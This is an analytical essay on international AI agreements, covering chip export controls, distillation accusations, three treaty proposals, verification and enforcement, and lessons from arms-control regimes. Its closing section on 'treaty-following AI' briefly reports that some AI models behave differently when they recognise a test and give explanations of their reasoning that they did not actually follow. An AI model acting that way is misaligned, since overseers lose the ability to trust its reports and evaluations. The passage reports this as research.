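Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chip controls covered more than a dozen countries by 2025. American officials say the controls keep the chips away from China's armed forces and intelligence services. The Chinese government says the United States is abusing national security arguments to hold back China's development.

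Because the controls depend on where a chip is going, they block harmless uses along with military ones. Baker and colleagues suggest that if someone could verify how buyers used the chips, Washington could drop some of the country-wide bans. The rules would then depend on what buyers do rather than who they are, so any buyer could comply.

Washington has also made exceptions in return for money. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. Supporters argued that the chip was a generation old and that sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware. Both points may be right, but taking a share of the revenue doesn't stop an army from using the chip, and it makes the security argument harder for Beijing to believe.

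The second dispute concerns distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing products. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

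The six companies may well have broken their suppliers' terms. But no international rule covers distillation, so the American agencies' finding concerns a breach of private contracts and rests on their own evidence, and no outside body can review it. It is also unclear how the agencies would treat an American company that did the same to a rival.

In October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers installing restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them over the internet, and it exempts technology that is already public. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. American officials give much the same reason for their own controls, and each government describes its rules as security measures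 while accusing the other of economic warfare.

### Three proposals and where they draw the line

Three proposals would replace some of these national decisions with shared ones. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, and their draft agreement would ban training that might produce it. They present the draft as an illustration and call its numbers guesses. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed earlier proposals and recommended a "conditional" treaty, which would pause only models that testers judge too dangerous. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies.

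| | Draft treaty | Conditional treaty | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the compute threshold | A secretariat, whose changes need a council majority to last beyond 30 days | Government AI safety institutes | The new organisation, with national regulators |
| Who inspects whom | International inspectors check every member | Institutes test models; international inspectors may check sites | The organisation audits countries, which oversee their own companies |
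| Who decides there was a breach | A 15-seat council | The institutes, for models; nobody named, for countries | The new organisation |
| By what vote | Majority | Not specified | Not specified |
| What follows | Restrictions, loss of chips, sanctions or force | Each country pauses its own developers | Loss of trade in AI products and chips |

All three use a compute threshold, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model above which a rule applies. Scholefield and colleagues found international proposals with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. European Union law uses 10²⁵, and a 2023 American order, since revoked, used 10²⁶.

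The proposed computing thresholds vary enormously. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10²² FLOP in roughly a week. At that speed, they would cross the lowest proposed threshold in less than a day and the American one in about 200 years. The choice of threshold determines whether a treaty binds only a handful of giant companies or also small firms and universities. Who can change the threshold later matters nearly as much, because better training methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability.

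### The draft treaty's council

Under the draft treaty, every member would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach that limit in under three hours. Members would report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance to a new International Superintelligence Agency, which could pause the runs. Smaller runs would need no permission.

The ban is the same for every country, but the rules on equipment favour countries that already have it. Sales of AI chips between members would normally go ahead. For chipmaking machines, the agency would first weigh the risk that the buyer might divert them or leave the treaty. This check is sensible, because a country could join, build up an industry and then withdraw. But countries with advanced chip factories could keep running them under monitoring, while a country trying to catch up, such as China, would need approval for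 each imported machine.

Members would have 120 days to declare the site of every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Large data centres could stay where they are, but the chips in smaller clusters might have to move to a larger site. The agency would monitor the declared sites continuously, using inspectors, cameras and power measurements. It would vary its methods according to each site's "sensitivity as relevant to national security". The draft sets no limits on this discretion, which would mostly benefit governments with large military data centres.

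To check for hidden sites, the agency could carry out up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. Each inspection would need approval from eight of the council's 15 members. The voting rules don't stop the accused state from voting, and it could also reject individual inspectors.

Suppose the accused votes no and each of the other 14 members decides independently. If each has a 70% chance of voting to inspect an ordinary state, the inspection goes ahead 91% of the time. If friendly ties lower that chance to 40% for a protected state, it goes ahead only 15% of the time. Under the chemical weapons rule, only a three-quarters vote stops an inspection. If the same council followed that rule, and each of the other members had a 60% chance of voting to stop the inspection, it would still go ahead about 96% of the time. Governments vote in blocs, so real figures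 would differ, but whether inspections go ahead by default matters a great deal.

The same council would rule on non-compliance. A member with a concern would notify the suspect, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain. If that did not settle the concern, the council would try for 24 hours to agree and then vote. Ten members make a quorum, so as few as six votes could decide a case. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats but no veto. In that respect the council is closer to the OPCW's Executive Council than to the Security Council, where Russia could protect Syria with its veto alone.

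Six members could still leave the post of the agency's director-general empty, because the appointment takes two-thirds of the votes. That would be harder to do than at the WTO, where one government stopped the appointment of appeal judges. But a single member could block an amendment.

### A right to strike

After a finding, the council could impose extra monitoring, make a state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on data centres. But a member could take such action without a finding or a vote if it judged for itself that there was "credible evidence" that somebody was trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty.

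The draft makes this right broad by counting any unauthorised AI development that breaks the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. An illegal training run just above 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore justify an attack, if force was necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Countries that had never joined, or had left, could also be targets.

The treaty's safeguards would require the attacker to publish its reasons, name its targets and stop once the threat had ended. They would also forbid it to use the threat as a pretext for changing a government or taking territory. The council would review each attack afterwards and could call for sanctions if it judged the attack unnecessary. In return, members would promise not to retaliate against attacks that met the conditions.

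Yudkowsky and Soares argue that states would act in self-defence whatever a treaty said, so spelling out the conditions for doing so strengthens deterrence and makes abuse easier to identify. They hope that short deadlines would persuade governments to wait for a ruling. As precedents they cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Both countries had given inspectors at least partial access, and the Security Council had authorised neither attack.

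Every member has the same right, but few could use it. The United States could disable a data centre in Ghana, but Ghana could not disable one in Texas or Inner Mongolia. Gathering chips into declared sites would also make them easier to destroy, which the draft's notes list as an advantage.

The draft's notes include a narrower alternative, in which the United States and China would begin by verifying each other and bring in other countries later. Those countries would have no part in the decisions at first.

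### National institutes and certified countries

The conditional treaty would have AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, set the compute threshold and examine models above it during development. If the institutes were not convinced that a model's risks were acceptable, the country where its developer worked would have to pause development.

This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which researchers disagree about. Scholefield and colleagues describe an argument by Luca Righetti that tests should be designed to show unmistakably that a model is dangerous, because a model that does well on biology questions may still be no help to a terrorist. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil argue that developers should have to provide positive evidence of safety. The difference matters most in unclear cases, where Righetti's approach would let a protected company continue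 unless somebody proved the danger, while under Miotti and Wasil's a hostile tester could hold up a rival's company by refusing to accept its evidence. Britain's institute has said that current tests cannot certify a model as safe, so unclear cases would be common.

The most revealing tests require access to a model's inner workings, and a government might allow only its own institute to run them on its companies' models. Other countries would have to accept the results. In early 2025 China had no official national institute, though researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that together did similar work. Scholefield and colleagues propose no voting rule for disagreements between institutes and no penalty for a country that refuses to pause its own developer. They say the treaty should ideally cover military models and must include the United States and China.

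Trager and colleagues leave military AI for a separate agreement, partly because they expect progress there to be slower. They propose an organisation modelled on the Financial Action Task Force and the UN agencies for aviation and shipping. National regulators would license training runs above a threshold such as 10²⁴ FLOP, as well as large data centres and the companies that use them. The organisation would check whether each country had suitable laws and enforced them. Poorer countries could ask it to monitor companies on their behalf.

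The penalty is exclusion from trade. Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. In the stronger version, a country would have to write these bans into its own law to be certified. Enforcement would then happen by default, and governments would have to act together to avoid it, whereas usually each government waits for another to impose the sanction.

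Trager and colleagues recognise that the scheme could unravel if one or two of the largest markets left, and that nobody has settled who would run the organisation. The permanent members of the Security Council shared an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from others, but their interests in AI differ. The organisation could belong to the UN, or be an independent non-profit or a partnership with companies. Its board might reserve seats for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. Trager and colleagues list weighted votes, permanent seats and consensus as ways to give powerful states more influence, without choosing among them.

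### What the verification reports leave to others

Two technical reports cover monitoring in far more detail. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask in effect how the United States and China could check on each other. Their three example tasks are locating AI chips, confirming that a known data centre is not running a large training job, and confirming that a test was run on the right model. Inspectors could start counting chips immediately, but many of the less intrusive methods need years of research.

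Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks, much as nuclear inspectors do. A checker must confirm that declared computing was used as claimed, and that no large amount of computing went undeclared. They describe six largely independent ways to do this, ranging from security features inside chips to programmes that protect whistleblowers. They consider only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months, which is well above the draft treaty's limit of 16.

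Both reports put enforcement outside their scope. Baker and colleagues also leave open which organisation should do the checking and what the rules should be. Scher and Thiergart add that governments may not need an agreement for a time if export controls and strong security preserve the American lead, because Washington could then control the most advanced AI through its own laws. A Chinese reader could reasonably take that as a reason for China to catch up before negotiating.

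The reports come closest to discussing punishment when they consider unclear evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest that the checker first ask for an explanation, then concentrate on the suspicious site, and then ask for more intrusive access. In an extreme case, it could demand that the suspect switch off some or all of its AI data centres during the investigation. A partial penalty, or a chance of one, might deter a government from building up a large breach through many small, doubtful acts.

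## What the record predicts for AI agreements

Unequal treatment entered the older agreements at different stages, with different results.

| Regime | Where inequality entered | What followed | What reduced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Criminal Court | Who joined, and whom prosecutors pursued | Withdrawals; US sanctions after warrants for an ally's leaders | Investigations outside Africa |
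| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | The rule itself, then the Board's findings | Few defections, but no agreed conference document since 2010 | The promise of disarmament, while governments believed it |
| Inspections in Iraq and Iran | Attacks by powerful states | Inspectors lost access | In Iraq, inspectors who worked only for the UN |
| Chemical weapons ban | Russian vetoes on investigation and punishment | Syria hid weapons until its government fell | A majority vote to name perpetrators |
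| US–Russian missile treaties | Almost nowhere | Disputes that nobody could settle, then collapse or expiry | Matched inspections |
| Nuclear test ban | On-site inspections that cannot start until more states ratify | An unresolved accusation against China | Sensor data for every signatory |
| Ozone treaty | Illegal production missing from governments' own figures | No finding against China, a mistaken one against Zambia | Independent air measurements |
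| World Trade Organization | Small winners too weak to retaliate | Antigua never used its award | Little; rulings by default fixed only the earlier stage |
| Financial Action Task Force | An early blacklist that exempted members | Complaints, then a new method | Reviews of every country by published criteria |

Monitoring was the most evenly applied stage of enforcement wherever a treaty fixed in advance who would monitor whom. Most problems arose later, when governments had to agree on a finding or act on one. Work on AI agreements has concentrated on monitoring, the easier part. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, seven of which include on-site inspectors, but its analysis stops at detecting violations and leaves open how to respond to them.

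### Five predictions

Nine regimes are too few for statistics, so the grades below depend on how often a pattern recurs and whether any case contradicts it.

The record strongly suggests that leading states will seek exemptions from an AI agreement. The five nuclear powers gave themselves a separate status, and American law lets the president refuse inspections that the chemical weapons treaty requires. The chemical ban also suggests that powerful states will sometimes settle for small exemptions. In an AI agreement, they will probably first seek to exempt military data centres. Civilian and military AI are becoming harder to separate (Rakotoarimanga, 2026, *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*), so an exemption for military computing could cover much of what the agreement is supposed to limit. Governments may also accept a rule but avoid checks on whether they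 follow it. Nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight, according to Uppsala University (2026). When Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own, neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

Agreements with unequal duties should last longer if the inequality is temporary and comes with compensation. The evidence for this is moderate and comes mainly from two treaties. Developing countries got later deadlines and money under the ozone treaty, and most met the deadlines. The nuclear treaty's inequality has no end date, and its members can no longer agree on new measures. But that treaty has survived since 1970, so open-ended inequality seems to make members less willing to accept more duties long before it makes them leave. In AI, countries that gave up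 advanced training would want access to models or a share of the profits. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article about binding AI systems to treaties, points out that the leading state could break such a promise once its lead was large enough. Compensating countries in advance would solve this, although a country compensated in chips could use them to cheat.

Governments will use discretion over findings to protect allies. The evidence for this is fairly strong, since the nuclear agency's Board spared South Korea and governments have been less likely to sanction states that vote with them. Some of the record also reflects a general reluctance to enforce, as when the Board was slow to act on Syria. AI rules would leave more room for favouritism if a breach depended on how dangerous a model was. Inspectors under the INF Treaty could tell missile types apart by their neutron emissions. *AI Researchers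 Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with AI, where methods for examining a model's inner workings cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. A compute threshold would leave less room for dispute, because inspectors can count chips.

The record moderately supports the prediction that inspectors will lose access if somebody uses their data for an attack. Iraq kept inspectors out for almost four years after the American spying and the bombing of 1998. Access also collapsed in Iran, although nobody has shown that inspection data guided the bombs there. Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency in November 2026 that talks on monitoring could not proceed amid "persistent, explicit, and public threats" from the US president, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. An attack may therefore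 be enough to end access even if inspection data played no part in it, though Iraq continued to admit inspectors after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. Inspectors could lose access in the same way under an AI agreement that listed data centres.

The prediction that strong states will turn on bodies that rule against them has strong support when a ruling affects war or national leaders, and much weaker support otherwise. The United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court, and Russia shut down the investigation that had blamed Syria. But the United States obeyed trade rulings on petrol and steel, and Turkey stayed in the Financial Action Task Force after the other members put it on the grey list. Many small defeats can still add up, as they did at the World Trade Organization, where the United States eventually stopped appeals from being heard at all. A great power might turn on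 an AI body much sooner, because a ruling that halted a leading company's newest model would do far more damage than the loss of a steel tariff.

### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

An AI agreement would have an advantage that most weapons treaties lacked, because few companies make advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could therefore track every new chip and, in the worst case, halt production. Chips already in use are harder to follow. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Satellites can find most large data centres, but small ones look like ordinary buildings, so detection will become harder if dangerous training needs fewer chips.

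*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives three reasons not to model AI agreements on nuclear ones. AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas the most important strategic use of nuclear technology is the bomb. AI also has no input as easy to control as enriched uranium or plutonium, because smugglers already move chips, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and anyone who has a trained model can copy it. Finally, a slightly better model is only slightly more useful, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't. The article recommends that governments learn instead from standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

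The argument is convincing for models already in circulation, which no inspector could collect. It is weaker for training the most advanced models, which still takes large data centres and chips from a few suppliers. The essay also makes an exception for superintelligence, which might give its creator a lasting advantage and which the strictest treaty proposals are meant to address.

History offers no obviously better model either. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) conclude that non-proliferation combined with norms of use is the only multilateral option with a strong precedent for powerful military technologies. They found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of such a technology when it had no ready substitute. The INF Treaty fits this pattern, since both sides gave up ground-launched missiles but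 kept those on ships and aircraft. Advanced AI may have no substitute, which would make restraint harder than in most of the cases in the table. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager also consider an international monopoly on AI development. It would need less intrusive monitoring but could erode national sovereignty, and governments would still have to agree on who ran it.

*Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues that private companies build the leading AI models and can change global security faster than states can design rules. A government could blame a company for a breach, much as South Korea blamed its scientists. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank that doubts arms control generally, predicts that American companies would mostly obey an agreement because the law would make them, while the Chinese Communist Party would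 make sure that its own members did not.

The CFC-11 case shows that Chinese companies can break a treaty for years, but Beijing cracked down once outsiders found the evidence. It also has the means to enforce AI rules, since it already requires companies to register and test their models (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). It is much less certain that regulators would apply a treaty to a project the government itself wanted. That is a good reason to insist on inspections in China, and American military projects would need them for the same reason.

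Speed may be the most important difference. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start, but only 5.7 months if it cheated at month 24, because computing power in the model doubles every six months. The less time a country has to respond, the more monitoring it needs to deter cheating. In Gan's example, that monitoring costs more than the pause is worth once the time to respond falls below 6.9 months, at about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the pause to month 32, and doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start.

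These numbers are illustrative, and Gan leaves out the risk that monitoring reveals secrets. Even so, a five-year pause, like the one the AI Futures Project has proposed, would need much cheaper monitoring or slower growth in computing power. A cap on chip production would slow that growth, but only two of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include one. Because a follower could catch up quickly, a state's friends could also protect it simply by delaying enforcement. The nuclear agency's Board took almost two years to move from a detailed report on Iran to a finding, longer than the follower in Gan's example ever needs to catch up.

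Late enforcement would also achieve less for AI than it has for chemical weapons. Inspectors watched Russia and the United States destroy theirs years behind schedule, but nobody could be sure that every copy of a trained model had been deleted. And a state with a decisive lead in AI might never have to fear retaliation.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate when a government would be better off not cheating. Suppose a government values winning the AI race at 1.5 times the present balance of power, values losing at nothing, and would have a 75% chance of winning if it broke the agreement first. Cheating is then worth about 0.75 × 1.5, or 1.13, compared with 1 for staying in. A chance of catastrophe of just over 11% makes cheating worth less than staying in, and Aarne and Petrie conclude that a perceived risk of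 about 10% could keep both sides in. But a government that put the risk at 2% would have a reason to cheat, so the agreement depends on both governments believing the risk is high enough.

### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley argues that improving one part of AI verification can worsen another. Suppose the United States and China agreed to declare every training run above a threshold. To check a declaration, monitors might want records of chips, networks and workloads. Those records would also reveal how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power and how its best laboratory works. Better analysis helps monitors find hidden training, but it also helps them work out a laboratory's schedule from routine reports, including old ones they have kept.

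A government worried about spying would hand over less data, leaving more doubt about whether it was complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country could use that doubt to demand more certainty, which would require more intrusive monitoring and revive the fear of spying. Daley's example is the debate about banning underground nuclear tests. Opponents of a ban correctly pointed out that a large cavity could muffle an explosion, but how much this mattered depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and secrecy.

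Nobody has measured this cycle in AI, and the missile scanner at Votkinsk is evidence against it. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) describes a conflict between transparency and security in every monitored agreement, more severe in some than in others. AI is probably one of the more severe cases, because the same cluster of chips can serve a commercial product and an intelligence agency. Daley accepts that nobody knows whether technology could prove compliance without revealing secrets when the other side is a determined state.

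Unclear evidence of breaches would make selective enforcement easier. Governments find it awkward to excuse an ally's obvious breach, but they can interpret unclear evidence in the ally's favor.

### Would a deal between two powers be enough?

Most of the problems in the table arise in agreements among many countries, and an AI agreement may not need many. If the United States and China inspected each other, as Washington and Moscow did, each could respond to a breach by resuming its own development, without allies having to judge the breach. Other governments' views on fairness would matter about as little as they did to the INF Treaty. This is a serious argument, and the missile treaties support it.

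AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) describes an AI slowdown agreement whose inspections would need no new technology. Inspectors from each country would work inside the other's AI companies, with read-only access to messages, code and computing records. They could also question employees and visit data centres, much as American and Russian inspectors visited missile bases in each other's countries.

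But the two powers could not do it alone. The companies that make advanced chips and their parts are in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea as well as the United States, and even this proposal relies on their production and sales records. Daley calls the two-country case a simplification and expects a real system to need cooperation from other states that host chips and cloud services. Washington could probably press the chip suppliers into cooperating, since most are in countries that rely on the United States. It would have less influence over the hosts of data centres, because there could be many more of them. If a host had to open its data centres while American and Chinese military sites stayed closed, it would have good reason to refuse, and a company that wanted to hide a training run would need only one such host.

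Wider fairness may therefore matter little at first and more later. Few countries now have enough chips to train the most advanced models. As training becomes more efficient, more countries will be able to break the rules or shelter someone who does. The two powers would then face the same limit as the superpowers in Coe and Vaynman's account of the nuclear treaty, who can coerce a few states but not dozens.

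Reciprocity between the two powers would also be weaker than it was for missiles. It works best between comparable rivals, but in Gan's model, the more similar the rivals are, the less time there is to respond. A follower six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as much computing power as the leader, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

### What the better designs would cost

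The Syrian case illustrated that better findings alone do little to make punishment more likely. In the simple model, they raise a protected state's chance of punishment only from 0.06 to 0.14. If 70% of findings also led to a consequence without a vote, the chance would be 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.50. The automatic consequence alone, with a finding in only 40% of cases, would give 0.22. An agreement therefore needs both reforms to bring the chance close to the 0.65 that an ordinary state faces.

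Matched inspections would let each side check the other without accusing it, especially under an annual quota like New START's. They would also expose some of the inspected country's secrets. AI Frontiers' 2026 essay plays this down on the grounds that staff turnover and hacking already spread companies' secrets. That may be true of commercial laboratories, but it is weak evidence about military ones. The country in the lead would also lose more from equal access.

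Shared data would let smaller countries judge accusations for themselves, as the network that detects nuclear tests does. Satellite images and chip makers' production records would be the best data to share, though the production records would reveal the companies' customers and sales. Laboratory records would be a poor choice, because every government that received them could study them for secrets. Sharing methods for testing models would have fewer drawbacks. The Carnegie Endowment argues that both the United States and China would benefit, since the next breakthrough could come from either.

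If a majority of members could find a state in breach, a single ally could not block the case, but great powers might refuse to join a body that could outvote them. Aarne and Petrie expect any major state to hold out for enough votes to block new rules by itself. Majorities can also abuse their power, as the chemical weapons treaty's members did when they dismissed José Bustani. Members could let a majority decide whether a breach had occurred and leave the penalty to the Security Council, but that would produce something like the 0.14.

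Published criteria make it easier to reach a finding against a well-connected state. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a proposal modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, in which cloud companies would fill the role of banks and countries would review one another. A compute threshold is an unusually clear criterion, but members would have to keep lowering it as training became more efficient, and they could bargain for exemptions at each revision.

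Limits on the use of inspection data would reduce *q*, the chance that a compliant state suffers anyway. A one-way rule on intelligence, like the one Blix insisted on in Iraq, would be a first step. Daley wants the inspected country to be able to check what monitors collected, kept and passed on. This would slow investigations, and inspectors could not return to data they had deleted. These limits also would not bind national intelligence agencies. A promise not to attack declared sites would address the fear more directly, but it would conflict with the right to strike in Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty.

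Chip suppliers could provide the automatic consequence by stopping deliveries to a country after a finding of violation, unless members voted to resume them. This would cost the suppliers sales and hurt harmless users in that country. Chips already delivered would continue to work, and the penalty would weaken as China made more of its own.

Enforcement would also be unequal. Dutch and Taiwanese companies might cut off China under American pressure, but Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence and would be very unlikely to cut off American companies on a council's orders. The chance of a response to an American violation might therefore stay near 0.2, and the overall chance of punishment near 0.14. Mistaken findings would also matter more, because the penalty would follow automatically. If a compliant state had a 0.1 chance of being penalised by mistake, deterrence would weaken,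 because the gap between a cheater's chance of being penalised and a compliant state's would shrink from 0.50 to 0.40.

Guarantees built into chips would depend less on suppliers' willingness to act against violators. Aarne and Petrie describe a security processor on each AI chip that could prove what the chip had computed. In one version, countries would use these proofs to check one another and would retaliate by ordinary means. In a stricter version, the chip would not run anything that broke an agreed rule, so it would block a protected state's breach before anyone had to vote on it.

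The main cost is making rivals trust the design. Some people suspect that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and Beijing could fear that these processors had been weakened too. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could build its own processor and put both on every chip, and the chip would shut down if the two disagreed. They think this might raise the extra cost from about 5% to 10%. Existing chips without the processor would need separate monitoring.

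The rules on the chips would also need updates. If every major power had to sign an update, each would have a veto, but if a majority were enough, it could write rules that crippled one country's chips. In the worst case, a state with a veto might find a way around the rules and then block the fix, leaving it the only country free of them. Partly for this reason, Aarne and Petrie think the version with proofs alone would probably be more stable. Under that version, a country that caught another cheating could resume its own work at once, but enforcement would again depend on someone responding.

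*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that governments build treaty commitments into software. They would use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, that follow orders unless an order would breach a chosen treaty. In principle, an agent would refuse such an order whether it worked for a protected state or a weak one, and no council would have to act. AI systems already have some of the necessary legal skill. In a 2025 international moot court competition, judges gave AI-written arguments average to superior scores without knowing that AI had written them, although they found the legal analysis weak.

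The agents' reliability is a larger problem. When researchers asked AI models how they had reached answers about international law, the models could describe the correct method but had not applied it. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. A government could train its agents to interpret a treaty in its favour, and the other parties would need proof that the agents in use were the ones it had promised. A loyal agent might even argue that treaties bind states and not software, unless the text covered agents explicitly. Someone would have to inspect the agents and rule on their mistakes, and allies could again protect one another. Even reliable agents would restrain only governments that chose to work through them. A government set on a forbidden training run could give the job to people or other agents.
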